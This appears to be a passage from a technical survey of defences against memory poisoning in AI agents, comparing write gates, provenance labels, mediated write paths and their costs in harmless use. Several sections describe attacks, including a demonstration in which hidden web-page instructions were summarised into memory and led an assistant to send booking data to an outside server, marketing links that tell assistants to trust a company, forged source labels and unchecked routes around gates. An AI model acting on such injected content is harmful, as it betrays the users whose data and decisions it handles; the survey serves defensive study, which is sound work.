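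The general rule did worst against attempts to overwrite an answer. In a narrower test of two such attacks, SAGE-Mem wrote 64.5% of the attempts to memory. BrowseGuard, an earlier set of browsing rules, blocked all 388 attempts, and the completion score was 0.155 under attack, close to 0.160 without attacks. According to the project page, the true rate of successful writes is probably below 0.3%, which is consistent with counting the 388 attempts in each of three runs. Repeated attempts are not fully independent, and counting each attempt only once raises the limit to about 0.8%. That is still a strong result, but it depended on rules written for these two attacks.

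Independent support is also hard to require when agents browse, because an agent that searches for an obscure fact may find it on only one page. A strict gate would keep the fact out of the agent's beliefs, while a lenient gate would admit it without a second source to check it against.

### Calibrating memory in a debate

Gemini-2.0-Flash scored records that it had helped to write. A language model that judges a record may share the mistakes of the model that wrote it, and a panel of such models may agree with whichever one sounds most certain. In *EQUIMEM* (May 2026), Meng, Narvekar and colleagues proposed a gate that doesn't use any model's verdict.

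It is for multi-agent debate, in which several agents discuss a problem and save their findings to a shared memory. In an example from the paper, the agents must say whether the directors of *Jaws* and *E.T.* were born in the same city. One agent confidently proposes a record stating that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*, although memory already contains the correct name, Steven Spielberg. A separate model that judges the record gives it a score of 0.78 and admits it.

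#### Why voting fails

Meng and colleagues treat each new record as a game. A contributor proposes it, and the other agents act as auditors. The contributor's payoff is

$$u_c = \Pr(\text{saved}) \times I - D$$

where $I$ is the record's influence on later searches and $D$ is how easily it can be detected as inconsistent with memory. Auditor $i$ receives

$$u_i = A - c_i s_i$$

where $A$ measures how well the record fits existing memory and $c_i$ is the cost of checking it. The value $s_i$ is 1 if the auditor checks and 0 otherwise. The game is at equilibrium when no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

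If the auditors vote, they can easily settle into an equilibrium where everyone approves without checking. With five auditors and majority rule, one vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. If each of the four approves 95% of the time, that happens in about 1.4% of votes, so an auditor gains almost nothing from careful checking. A majority can also agree to approve everything or to block every proposal from one contributor.

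EquiMem therefore ignores votes. It computes a score from the memory and from searches that the auditors were already making.

#### How the score works

For memory that stores text as vectors, the program starts with how crowded the area around a new record is. A record with many close neighbours could turn up in a wide range of searches, which would give it unusual influence. For a single record, the score is

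$$\rho_{\text{detect}} = 1 - \frac{r}{\bar r}$$

where $r$ is its number of close neighbours and $\bar r$ is the running average.

The program then picks one pending search at random from each auditor and runs it with and without the new record. It measures how much the ranked results change, as a distance $d_i$ from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), and averages over the $n$ auditors:

$$\rho_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i d_i$$

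The weight $w_i$ is the auditor's credibility, which falls when the auditor submits an invalid search. In the film example, one auditor's search for the director of *E.T.* returned Spielberg before the program added the false record, which then ranked first. The distance was 0.87, and $\rho_{\text{align}}$ was 0.18.

The combined score is $\rho = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{detect}} \times \rho_{\text{align}}}$, so a record needs to score reasonably well on both parts. The threshold is the median score of recently saved records. The film record scored 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52, so EquiMem rejected it. Records that pass keep their score as a weight, and records with lower weights are less likely to appear in later searches.

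When memory is stored as a graph of facts, EquiMem checks whether a new link fits the links around it, whether existing paths support it, and whether it connects to the paths that auditors are following. In one household task, an agent recorded that a mug was hot and in the cabinet before anyone had heated it. No existing path led from the mug to the cabinet, and EquiMem rejected the record. A filter for statistically unusual text admitted the same record, and the other agents treated the task as complete and stopped.

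#### What the game theory establishes

The game theory is a good reason to stop using votes, but it doesn't show that the replacement score identifies true records. Meng and colleagues define detectability as $D = 1 - \rho$ and fit with memory as $A = 2\rho - 1$, so a contributor with a low-scoring record is easy to detect by definition. Their theorem shows that agents have less reason to propose or approve records that score badly, but it doesn't establish how often false records score well.

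The score may also penalise useful corrections. If memory wrongly named Hooper and an agent proposed Spielberg, the correct record would displace the wrong one in the same search. The distance would be just as large as before, so the score would favour keeping the error already in memory.

#### Results and inconsistencies

The main tests had no attackers, so most of the errors came from the agents themselves. The table shows results for six agents running Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, with one debate framework and one vector memory. Scores are out of 100.

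| Method | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.6 | 19.8 | 47.3 | 23.5 |
| Shared memory, no gate | 33.6 | 20.7 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| Model judges each record | 41.4 | 22.8 | 60.3 | 31.8 |
| A-MemGuard | 44.5 | 32.7 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| EquiMem | 56.1 | 38.8 | 66.0 | 55.0 |

EquiMem had the best average on all four tasks, although its standard deviations across five runs were between 6 and 11 points. It added less than 5% to the running time, while the model judge added 52% to 60%. Meng and colleagues say that EquiMem ranked first with every model they tried, but with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B the filter for unusual text did slightly better in two of eight comparisons.

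The search comparison seems to account for much of the performance. In a related setup, removing it lowered the HotpotQA score from 52.0 to 39.4. But the program that produced these results can't match the printed formulas exactly. In the film example, the false record had 1.42 times the average number of neighbours, so the formulas give a negative $\rho_{\text{detect}}$, yet the paper reports 0.31. Under the same formulas, even a record with an average number of neighbours would score about zero and fail.

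The threshold has a similar problem because it is the median score of saved records, and only records that score above it are saved, so it should keep rising. If proposals' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to at least 0.75 once new records had replaced the old ones in the calculation, and then to at least 0.875. But the thresholds in the paper's examples stay near 0.5.

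When three of the six agents were hostile, EquiMem's results fell by 9% to 16%, compared with 19% to 35% for the model judge and the text filter. Meng and colleagues describe these attacks as adapted to each defence. However, their attack on vector memory puts the false record in the crowded region that EquiMem penalises, and they note that their graph attack fails EquiMem's path check. An attacker who avoided the crowded region and passed the path check might do much better.

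They credit the credibility weights with much of this resistance, but the formula for vector memory doesn't support that. Suppose that, for a false record, three honest auditors' searches have a distance of 0.75 and two hostile auditors' unrelated searches have a distance of 0. Then $\rho_{\text{align}}$ is 0.55. Cutting the hostile auditors' weights to zero doesn't change the score, because their terms in the sum were already zero. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of auditors would then lower the score to 0.25 and make the false record easier to reject. The graph formula doesn't have this problem, because a lower weight there removes an auditor's support for a record.

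#### When the auditors share the mistake

Meng and colleagues report cases where their own method fails. In the first rounds of a debate, memory may contain nothing relevant, so no search result changes and a false record can receive a perfect score. In another case, a conversation placed a woman's new job in Boston, but the model tended to associate new jobs with New York. Four of the five auditors searched for her job in New York. The false record fitted their searches, scored 0.70 against a threshold of 0.55 and entered memory.

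The EquiMem paper attributes this to the data, not to EquiMem's design. But shared model errors were a reason for building EquiMem, and they remained after the model judge was removed because the same model also wrote the searches. The paper suggests using agents built on different models, which should help if those models make different mistakes.

### The same update at three gates

Suppose agents have stored a supplier's delivery time as 10 days, and a new record lists it as 20. The new record might be the result of a mistake, an attack or a real change in delivery time.

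| Gate | Support it needs | How a false update gets in | How a true update stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | A known correct answer | Nobody has the answer, and the guard model finds the record convincing | The guard model gives every record a low score |
| SAGE-Mem | Independent sources that agree | The attacker controls several sources that look unrelated | Only the supplier has announced the change, or old evidence still says ten days |
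| EquiMem | Relevant memory and agents with different errors | The agents share the mistake, or memory has nothing about the supplier | The new figure displaces the old one in the agents' searches |

SAGE-Mem and EquiMem both favour existing memory, because each treats conflict or disruption as a warning. This is reasonable when most stored records are correct, but it makes an early error harder to fix. The supplier's own notice of a delivery time should also count for more than any number of other pages.

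### Labels in place of removal

An older approach is to keep a record and label its origin. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) proposed this for messages between agents. Sunil and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that malicious instructions can spread through agents' ordinary communication. Labelling avoids having to separate good text from bad, but it works only if something acts on the label.

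Later systems attach more information to each record. When the program writes a record, Lin and colleagues' MemCube adds its source, version, sensitivity and time. But in the AppWorld tests, an owner's name at the end of a record barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 5 misused the record. Pandey also tested a browsing version of SAGE-Mem that relied on origin alone. It wrote fewer of the answer-overwriting attacks to memory than the general version did (33.3% against 64.5%), but agents retrieved more of them (83.0% against 55.2%).

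A link to the original source helps only if the agent follows it when needed. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents that could inspect only some of the sources behind their memories. They frequently relied on a rule that a newer record had withdrawn, even though the link would have led them to the correction. Rules for choosing which memories to check restored accurate decisions.

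*SAFE-Mem*, from October 2026, has the program act on the label. It stores a claim from a document as a description of what the document said. If a web page told the agent to send invoices to a new address, the note would record that the page said this, rather than storing the address as a rule. The program uses its own records of how the text arrived, along with the user's words, to decide what authority the note has.

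*SAFE-Mem* doesn't try to keep harmful text out of memory. It stored the injected content in 57.6% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 38.0% on GPT-5.6-terra, the latter being the highest rate of any defence tested on that model. But attacks using the five paraphrased copies that defeated A-MemGuard in most tests succeeded against SAFE-Mem at most 7.5% of the time.

The researchers also rewrote the MPBench attacks to target SAFE-Mem's design, for example by signing a document in the account owner's name. The strongest rewrite raised the success rate against undefended agents by 7.8 to 20.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Against SAFE-Mem, the rate changed by at most 1.4 points, and recall of useful memories stayed between 81.1% and 87.5%. These attackers controlled only the content of documents. An attacker who took over the owner's account could give instructions that the program would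 correctly label as the owner's.

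## Covering every route into the store

The catch rates of these gates apply only to records that reach them. If a share $q$ of harmful records passes through a gate, and the gate stops a share $d$ of the ones it checks, the system as a whole stops

$$q \times d$$

If a gate checks only half of the harmful writes and stops 90% of those, it stops 45% of all harmful writes. The real figure could be much lower, because an attacker who knows of an unchecked route can send everything that way.

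The standard remedy in computer security is complete mediation, meaning every route to a protected operation passes through the check. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, lists routes that developers could easily forget, such as retries, a second set of credentials, shell commands and background processes. A fallback that lets requests through when the gate fails also leaves them unchecked. *ZeroGate* recommends trying to reach the protected service directly with the agent's own credentials, then switching the gate off and checking that no other process can get through. Observation mode can reveal missing routes, but it doesn't show that the gate can block anything.

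### An agent that cannot write to its own memory

If an agent's runtime (the program that runs it) can write to memory directly, a gate works only when the runtime calls it. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a design called Mediated Write-Path (MWP) that removes this dependence. The runtime has no credentials for writing to memory and can only propose updates to a single commit gate, which stores or refuses them. An agent under an attacker's influence can therefore request a harmful write but cannot carry it out itself.

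*SecureClaw* (2026) separates requests from execution in the same way for actions with outside effects. The runtime proposes an action and its inputs, and a trusted gateway adds the verified identity of the caller and the session. A memory gate needs similar protection for its source labels. If the agent wrote the labels itself, text on a web page that led it to save a false claim might also lead it to name the user as the source.

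According to the MWP paper, a refused update can still cause trouble by leaving traces in the store or by reaching the agent's next turn.

#### Traces in the store

The researchers define "core non-formation" as a refusal that leaves no stored record, no entry in the search index and no change in the memory's version number. All 150 attack trials met this definition when the gate had trustworthy labels for each update's source and class.

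LateGate applies the same policy as MWP but writes the update first and removes it if the gate refuses it. In the comparison between them, the removal deleted the stored record, but the version number had already advanced, and probes showed that the update had been visible in the meantime. Because the policy is the same in both designs, this is a cleaner test of placement than the comparison of cleaning messages before or after summarising them.

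A brief period of visibility matters more when many agents share the store. If reads arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second and the update stays visible for $w$ seconds, the chance of at least one read in that time is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda w}$$

If 100 agents each read memory about once a minute, there is a 57% chance that at least one will read it during the half second an update is visible. The read does harm only if it retrieves that update. But an agent that retrieves it can repeat its claim in a new record, and deleting the original won't remove the copy.

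Developers might write to the store before checking the entry to save time, though the saving can be small. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), the median write through the gate took 11 milliseconds. About 70% of that was spent on a log that protects against data loss, while the policy rules took only microseconds. A gate that waits for a language model to check each entry would be much slower, so developers would have more reason to write first.

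#### Refused text in the next turn

When an agent proposes a memory, the result becomes part of its next input, as with any other action, so a refused update can return to the agent. Suppose the agent proposes to save a supplier's new bank details and the gate refuses. The store stays clean, but if the refused text is still in the agent's input, the agent may pay the wrong account on its next turn.

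MWP links the gate's verdict to the loop so that refused updates stay out of the next turn. This reduced the measured leak rate from 100% to 0%. A scan of the store would not have detected the leak. However, the result covers only the proposed update. The agent may still have the web page behind the update in its input, and could act on the page directly or propose the same claim in different words.

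A harmful claim can also return to memory through the agent's own decisions. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), the store held a withdrawn record and its replacement. A filter that kept withdrawn records from the agent eliminated unsafe actions, as long as the researchers discarded each decision afterwards. When they instead saved unsafe decisions through the memory system's ordinary input, later agents acted unsafely in 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8% of runs at three successive steps, even with the filter on. These are not overall failure rates, because every chain of decisions began with an unsafe one. The filter missed the saved decisions because they were new records and nothing marked them as withdrawn.

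#### What the commit gate still lets in

MWP controls the route into memory, but its gate must still check the content. In one experiment, the gate accepted every harmful update that had an acceptable source and contained no suspicious keywords. The researchers conclude that controlling the write path does not address harm from records that are each acceptable on their own, such as the fragments in *MemPoison*.

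The gate also depends on accurate labels. When 20% of labels were wrong at random, at least 86.7% of the attacks in the label-dependent tests still left nothing in memory. When an attacker forged specific labels, the protection collapsed. The failures in these tests probably came from attacks that the gate accepted, because a wrong label can change the gate's decision but gives a refused update no new way to leave traces. If so, the 150 successes in the main test depended on accurate labels as well as the separation of credentials.

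### Amazon's guidance on the four inputs

AgentCore Memory, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), first stores messages as short-term events, and a separate process later extracts long-term memories from them. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists four kinds of content that need checking: user input, tool output, messages between agents, and consolidation, in which the system summarises or merges existing events. Dash and colleagues' four write channels overlap with these but are distinguished mainly by what triggers the write.

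AWS warns that checking only the public interface leaves tool output, agent messages and consolidation open. It recommends three layers of checks. One tests the format and length of the input, another uses AWS's Guardrails filters to look for prompt injection and banned content, and the last tests whether the input fits the current task. The system should block and log clearly harmful content and hold ambiguous content for a person to review.

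Because extraction happens after an event is stored, AWS advises customers to run Guardrails before storing the event and again before consolidation. The early check follows the same logic as sanitising before summarising. AWS gives no test results to show that the procedure works. AWS also makes customers responsible for validating input and helping to prevent prompt injection.

The advice on the later check, before consolidation, is less complete because none of the ten implementation steps explains how to add it. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state*, a scale of five maturity levels, first includes a shared validation process for all write paths at level four. A customer could apparently reach level three, which includes Guardrails, with some of those paths still unchecked.

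#### New ways to write long-term memories

In September 2026, AgentCore Memory gained a route that skips short-term events. Developers can use the `IngestData` operation to send content straight to extraction (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory*, 2026). AWS's *Self-managed strategy* describes another route, in which customers run their own extraction process and write the finished records in batches.

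| Operation | What it writes | Would a check placed only before `CreateEvent` see it? |
|---|---|---|
| `CreateEvent` | A short-term event, for later extraction | Yes |
| `IngestData` | Content for extraction, with no event | No |
| `BatchCreateMemoryRecords` | Finished long-term records | It may see the original messages, but not the records |
| `BatchUpdateMemoryRecords` | Changes to long-term records | No |

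The last column follows from how the operations work and is not a finding by AWS. AWS's *Ingest content into long-term memory* says that `IngestData` does not send content to extraction processes that customers run themselves. A customer who has built a check into such a process would therefore need another check before each `IngestData` call.

AWS advises customers to restrict which roles can call `CreateEvent`. To get closer to MWP, a customer could deny the agent all four operations and grant them only to a separate gate. This would close the direct routes, but for the first two operations the gate would check the message, not the memory that a model later extracts from it. The model could still drop an expiry date or make a claim sound more certain when it summarises the message.

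### A web page that reached memory through a summary

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how tool output can enter memory. For the demonstration, Unit 42 built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a separate AWS product that summarises each session and loads the summary in later ones. The team did not attack real users.

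The user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. A tool fetched the page, and the page's text was added to the session record. When the session ended, the summariser copied the instructions into memory. In a later session, the program loaded them into the assistant's system instructions, and the assistant sent the user's booking information to an outside server while completing a new booking normally.

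The replies in both sessions looked ordinary, so a filter on replies would not have helped. Each user had a separate memory, which limited the damage to the person who had shared the link. If several users had shared a store, the same summary could have affected all of them.

Amazon told Unit 42 that customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off for its demonstration. It agreed that Guardrails and Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt could mitigate this attack, and said the problem was not a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform. But it reported no run with either protection on, so the demonstration doesn't show how well they work.

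These protections also depend on where they are applied. The pre-processing prompt checks user input, but here the user had only asked for help with a travel page. The harmful instructions arrived later, in the tool's output, which a filter would need to check separately. AWS calls the retrieval of outside content "the most commonly missed surface" in defences against prompt injection.

### Links that fill in the user's message

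Microsoft (2026) found attempts to influence AI assistants' memory in ordinary web marketing. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The links often appeared as buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a pre-filled message that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the cases involved real businesses rather than criminal hackers.

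These were real attempts, but Microsoft does not report how many changed an assistant's memory. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its Copilot assistant filters known attack patterns, separates user instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete saved memories. Microsoft also says researchers could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier.

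Separating user instructions from outside content may not help much against these links, because they put the company's words in the user's own message. A program that labels text by channel would attribute those words to the user. Forged labels had a similar effect when they defeated MWP, though here the company doesn't tamper with any labels. To avoid this, the assistant would have to record that a link had supplied the message, and could then ask before saving anything from it. Looking for words such as "remember" would catch the prompts that Microsoft found, but it would also flag many genuine requests.

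### Files and saved code

An agent that can edit files may be able to change its memory without using the memory tool. OpenClaw acknowledges this limit in its own design. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends a signature that can reveal such changes. When the program saves a sensitive record, it uses a secret key $k$ to compute a short code:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \text{record})$$

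Before using the record, the program recomputes its code. If someone has edited the record without the key, the codes won't match. This works only if the agent cannot use the key. A false record that came through the normal route would still have a valid code, and a separate code for each record doesn't reveal that a record is missing.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a single system of ten checkpoints meant to cover both files and memory. Five of them, including the one for memory writes, only record where content came from. The other five allow or block actions, such as writing a file outside the agent's temporary folder. The system therefore lets a suspicious memory in but can block an action that depends on it.

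The checkpoints still don't cover some storage, such as data saved by browser plugins. The system treats anything without a source label as untrusted, which is safer than assuming it is clean. But it also has to detect when the agent uses an unlabelled item. If the agent reads the item through an unmonitored route, the later check may have no record that the agent's action depended on it.

Saved code needs its own check, because a personal rule can remain in the code after a sanitiser has removed it from the accompanying text. Graph memory has a similar problem, since a new link can change which facts a search returns without changing the wording of any fact.

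### Agents that share internal model states

Some agents pass information to each other without writing it as text. As a language model reads, it saves intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When two agents use the same model, one can give its cache to the other, which continues from there. *LCGuard* (2026) describes these caches as a form of shared working memory.

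Developers have a reason to let agents exchange caches instead of text. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that doing so improves accuracy on mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming tasks, and requires no extra training. But a gate that checks sentences cannot check a cache, which consists of numbers. The sender could also provide a text version, but the gate would need a way to confirm that it matched the cache. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites earlier research on attacks through these handoffs, which also argued that inspecting visible text is not enough.

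The defences for caches address narrower problems. *LCGuard* changes a cache before sharing it, to make private information harder to recover. *KVMARK* uses a fragile watermark, a hidden mark meant to break if someone alters the cache on its way to the next agent. Neither is designed to detect a false claim that the sender has already accepted. If the sender has read a poisoned web page, its cache can arrive with the watermark intact and still carry the page's influence to the next agent.

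## What memory defences cost in harmless use

A gate that covers every route into memory also checks harmless writes, which make up nearly all writes in ordinary use. Two studies from 2026 measured how memory defences affect agents' performance in such use. In one, four defences caused no detectable loss of accuracy when an agent answered questions about ordinary conversations. In the other, a stricter defence kept out most harmful emails but slightly lowered the agents' scores on office tasks. However, the conversations in the first study contained little that resembles an attack, and the second study used only 32 harmless messages. Neither measured the damage from rewriting harmless records.

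### Four defences with no attack

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran the same agent with and without each defence. The agent stored its memories in Mem0 and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to extract them and to answer questions. It read five long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each condition three times.

Three of the defences act when the agent writes to memory. Sanitisation searches the text for suspicious patterns, provenance checking examines the recorded source, and anomaly detection uses a language model to check each turn of the conversation. The fourth, a reranker, acts when the agent reads from memory. It uses a language model to judge the retrieved memories and drops those judged untrustworthy. Bhowmik also describes defences that act just before an agent carries out an action, but tested none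 of them, so the study doesn't measure their effect on harmless use.

The measure of utility was the change in accuracy on the same questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 grading the answers. Overhead was

$$\frac{\text{tokens used by the defence}}{\text{tokens used by the agent without it}}$$

where a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which providers charge for language models.

| Defence | Stage | What it removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
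|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Write | Nothing | No detectable loss | 0% |
| Provenance checking | Write | Nothing | No detectable loss | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Write | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | Read | 2.2% of the memories it judged | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | Both | – | +4.7 | 4.5% |

The read stage used more tokens and withheld more harmless memories than the write stage. The reranker dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory because an agent retrieves several for each question. With ten memories per question and independent errors, a 2.2% rate would affect 20% of questions. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two contained anything that could justify dropping them.

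Each mistake at the write stage lasts longer, however, because a refused turn is missing for every later question.

The 4.7-point gain is probably not a benefit of anomaly detection, since there was no attack and removing nine harmless turns should not make an agent much better at answering questions. Bhowmik notes that blocking a turn changes the memories that Mem0 extracts afterwards, so the two agents end up with different stores. If that difference can raise accuracy by 4.7 points, it could also hide a real loss of a few points. For the reranker, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

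#### A cost that mostly disappeared

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and dropped 33.6% of the legitimate memories it evaluated. It concluded that how much a defence impaired harmless use depended more on its position than on whether it used a language model.

Bhowmik later found that the reranker condition had used gpt-4o-mini, while the undefended agent had used a different model. Changing the model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The 33.6% figure is exactly the 756 dropped memories listed in the earlier results divided by the 2,250 turns in the conversations, rather than by the number of memories the reranker judged, so the true share was probably much lower.

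The revised results no longer support a general rule about position and accuracy. Of the four defences, only two use extra tokens, because they call a language model.

The earlier code also treated a failed call to the judging model as a verdict that the content was harmless. A defence with many failed calls would therefore have seemed to disrupt harmless use very little, because much of the content was never checked. The revised code stops the run when a call fails.

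#### When no cost means no effect

A defence can also cause few errors in harmless use because it rarely intervenes. Pan and colleagues measured both protection and errors on harmless memory, using questions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had answered correctly without a defence. Sanitisation caused no errors but lowered the average attack success rate only from 58.8% to 58.5%. Task Shield, which checks whether content serves the user's task, caused errors on 1.2% of the questions and lowered the rate to 54.3%. A-MemGuard caused errors on 2.4% and lowered it to 50.6%. In this test, the defences that stopped more attacks also caused more errors.

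Bhowmik's conversations contained nothing for sanitisation or provenance checking to flag. An office assistant, however, reads legitimate instructions from colleagues, new payment details and changes to procedures, all of which can resemble an attack. The sanitiser in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* rejected every candidate record in one run, so a defence that does no harm in friendly conversation may make an agent much less useful elsewhere.

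### A stricter defence for an office assistant

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this more difficult setting in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They gave five memory systems the same email and calendar tools and ran each with four language models. The attacker could only send the user an email or a calendar invitation. With no defence, the agents stored about 98% of the harmful messages, and the attacks then changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time.

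Existing detectors caught few of the politely worded messages. PromptArmor flagged 85% of the messages that gave direct commands but only 6% of those that presented the same content as a friendly update. Torres and colleagues therefore built AM-Sentry, which also considers who sent a message and what kind of information it contains. It has three policies for saving memories and an optional screen that rechecks them when the agent retrieves them.

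The loosest policy only asks a language model whether a record will be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties from 0 to 1, then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

Here $u$ is the record's future usefulness and $r$ is its reliability. The value $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The value $o$ ranges from 1 for the user to 0 for an unknown source. The program saves the record if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

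These weights can let harmful records through and block useful ones. An untrusted outsider has an $o$ of 0.2, so a new email address from that person has a $V$ of 0.08 and passes the risk test, even though a false address could redirect confidential messages. A completely reliable record that the model rates as useless has a $U$ of exactly 0.4, so the program refuses it. An agent could fail to save the location of a team lunch this way and be unable to give it when asked.

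The strictest policy scores each record on seven properties and rejects any record that seems too likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully, whatever its other scores. A second model then checks for signs that the message manipulated the first model.

#### Protection and useful memory

The middle policy still saved 70% to 84% of the harmful messages to memory with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy saved an average of 15% with the three larger models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen to the strictest policy brought the average success rate of complete attacks below 12% with the larger models and to 20% with Llama.

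To measure how much the defences impair normal use, Torres and colleagues gave the agents 32 harmless emails and calendar events from a simulated working week. Some changed earlier information, such as a deadline or a meeting time. The agents then answered questions and carried out tasks that depended on those emails and events.

The main results are for A-Mem, one of the five memory systems. Most models' F1 scores, which here measure how closely an answer matches a reference, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest policy or the retrieval screen. Their accuracy in choosing tools changed little. Llama did worse even under the loosest policy because it refused harmless and harmful records alike. ExpeL, which stores examples of completed tasks, also tended to do worse as the policies became stricter.

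This looks like a good trade for a capable model, but 32 messages are too few to measure a low false positive rate. A gate that wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages would still have about a 72% chance of refusing none of the 32. The attackers also didn't know about AM-Sentry, so it may protect less well against someone who tailors messages to its scoring rules.

### Lost records and blurred records

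A defence can damage useful memory by refusing a record or making it less precise. Suppose a supplier writes, "Delivery takes ten days, but frozen goods take three." A write gate might refuse the message and lose both delivery times, or a sanitiser might shorten it to "Delivery takes about ten days" and lose the exception for frozen goods.

A lost record usually leaves some evidence. The gate can log the refusal, and an agent that finds nothing may tell the user that it doesn't know. With the blurred record, the agent finds a relevant answer, has no reason to search further, and tells the user that frozen goods take ten days. The number of stored records looks normal, and a test would reveal the damage only if it included a question about frozen goods.

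Neither of the two main studies measured blurring. AM-Sentry saves or refuses whole records, and Bhowmik's sanitiser never found anything to change. The closest evidence comes from agents that rewrite their own memories to make them more useful.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 turn worked solutions to visual puzzles into general lessons. They used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Average accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first pass through the material to 38.5% after the tenth, although the model had correct solutions throughout. One cause was that the rewritten lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, much as the delivery record lost its exception for frozen goods.

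A security sanitiser has a different purpose and may rewrite each record only once. In a smaller test on 19 puzzles, rewriting all the material at once did no measurable damage, but updating the memory after each puzzle cut accuracy to about half. The risk is therefore probably greatest for running summaries, where a model rewrites its own earlier text at every turn.

*AMBER* (2026) gives an example from web browsing. When a website rejected an action, an agent that overwrote its memory recorded the error at first, but only 25.6% of runs still had that information after two steps and 0.8% after five. The agent then repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added to its memory, and nothing indicated that it had earlier recorded the error.

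Keeping the original next to the rewritten version would make blurring easier to find, because a program could compare the two and flag missing numbers, dates, names or exceptions. However, agents shouldn't normally search the originals, which may contain the harmful text that the sanitiser removed. Old versions can also mislead agents when there is no attack. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that retrieved both an outdated fact and its replacement sometimes chose the outdated one, while agents using regularly rewritten summaries handled changes better.

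### Ten harmful writes in 10,000

The earlier example of a gate's error rates assumed 100 harmful messages in 10,000, but in ordinary use harmful writes may be much rarer. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 writes are harmful, and a gate detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100$$

The gate flags 9 harmful records and about 100 harmless ones, so about 8% of the records it flags are harmful. One harmful record still enters memory.

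The 1% is an assumption, and measured rates fall on both sides of it. Bhowmik's anomaly detector wrongly blocked 0.4% of turns, and the reranker dropped 2.2% of memories. A detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) had a false positive rate of 10.3%, because it flagged agents that looked up harmless stored facts to check them before writing. These rates count different things, but applying each to the same 10,000 writes shows how much the result can vary:

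| False positive rate | Harmless records flagged | Alarms that are correct | Time to review all alarms, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 18% | 49 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 1.8 hours |
| 2.2% | 220 | 4% | 3.8 hours |
| 10.3% | 1,029 | 0.9% | 17 hours |

Some of the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested were far worse, flagging about half of harmless inputs.

#### Blocking

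At a 1% false positive rate, blocking loses about 11 harmless records for each harmful one it stops. This is worthwhile if a harmful record would do more than 11 times as much damage as losing a typical harmless one. An instruction to send payments to a new account could easily do that much damage, but a rude comment or a misplaced formatting preference might not. A system could therefore block more readily when a record affects money, access or who receives private data.

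The 100 harmless records may also be unusually important. If a gate tends to flag changes, many of its false alarms will be genuine new addresses, deadlines and procedures. Tests that store all the necessary information before the defence starts, like the clean tasks of Gao and colleagues, will not detect these false alarms.

#### Rewriting

Rewriting only the 109 flagged records would preserve some of the useful information in the 100 harmless ones. But it could also leave some of the harmful content in the other nine, which the program would then store as if they were clean.

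Some sanitisers rewrite every record, including all 9,990 harmless ones. If rewriting removed an important detail from 2% of those, it would damage about 200 records, twice as many as the blocking gate would lose, and none would appear in a log of refusals. Rewriting is safer when the program can specify exactly what to remove, such as a card number, than when a model has to decide which parts of a message matter.

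#### Quarantine

Quarantine makes a false alarm reversible, which suits a gate when 92% of its alarms are false. But the record stays unavailable until a person or another check approves it, so an urgent change of address could arrive too late. Reviewers who see 11 harmless records for every harmful one may also start approving records without much thought.

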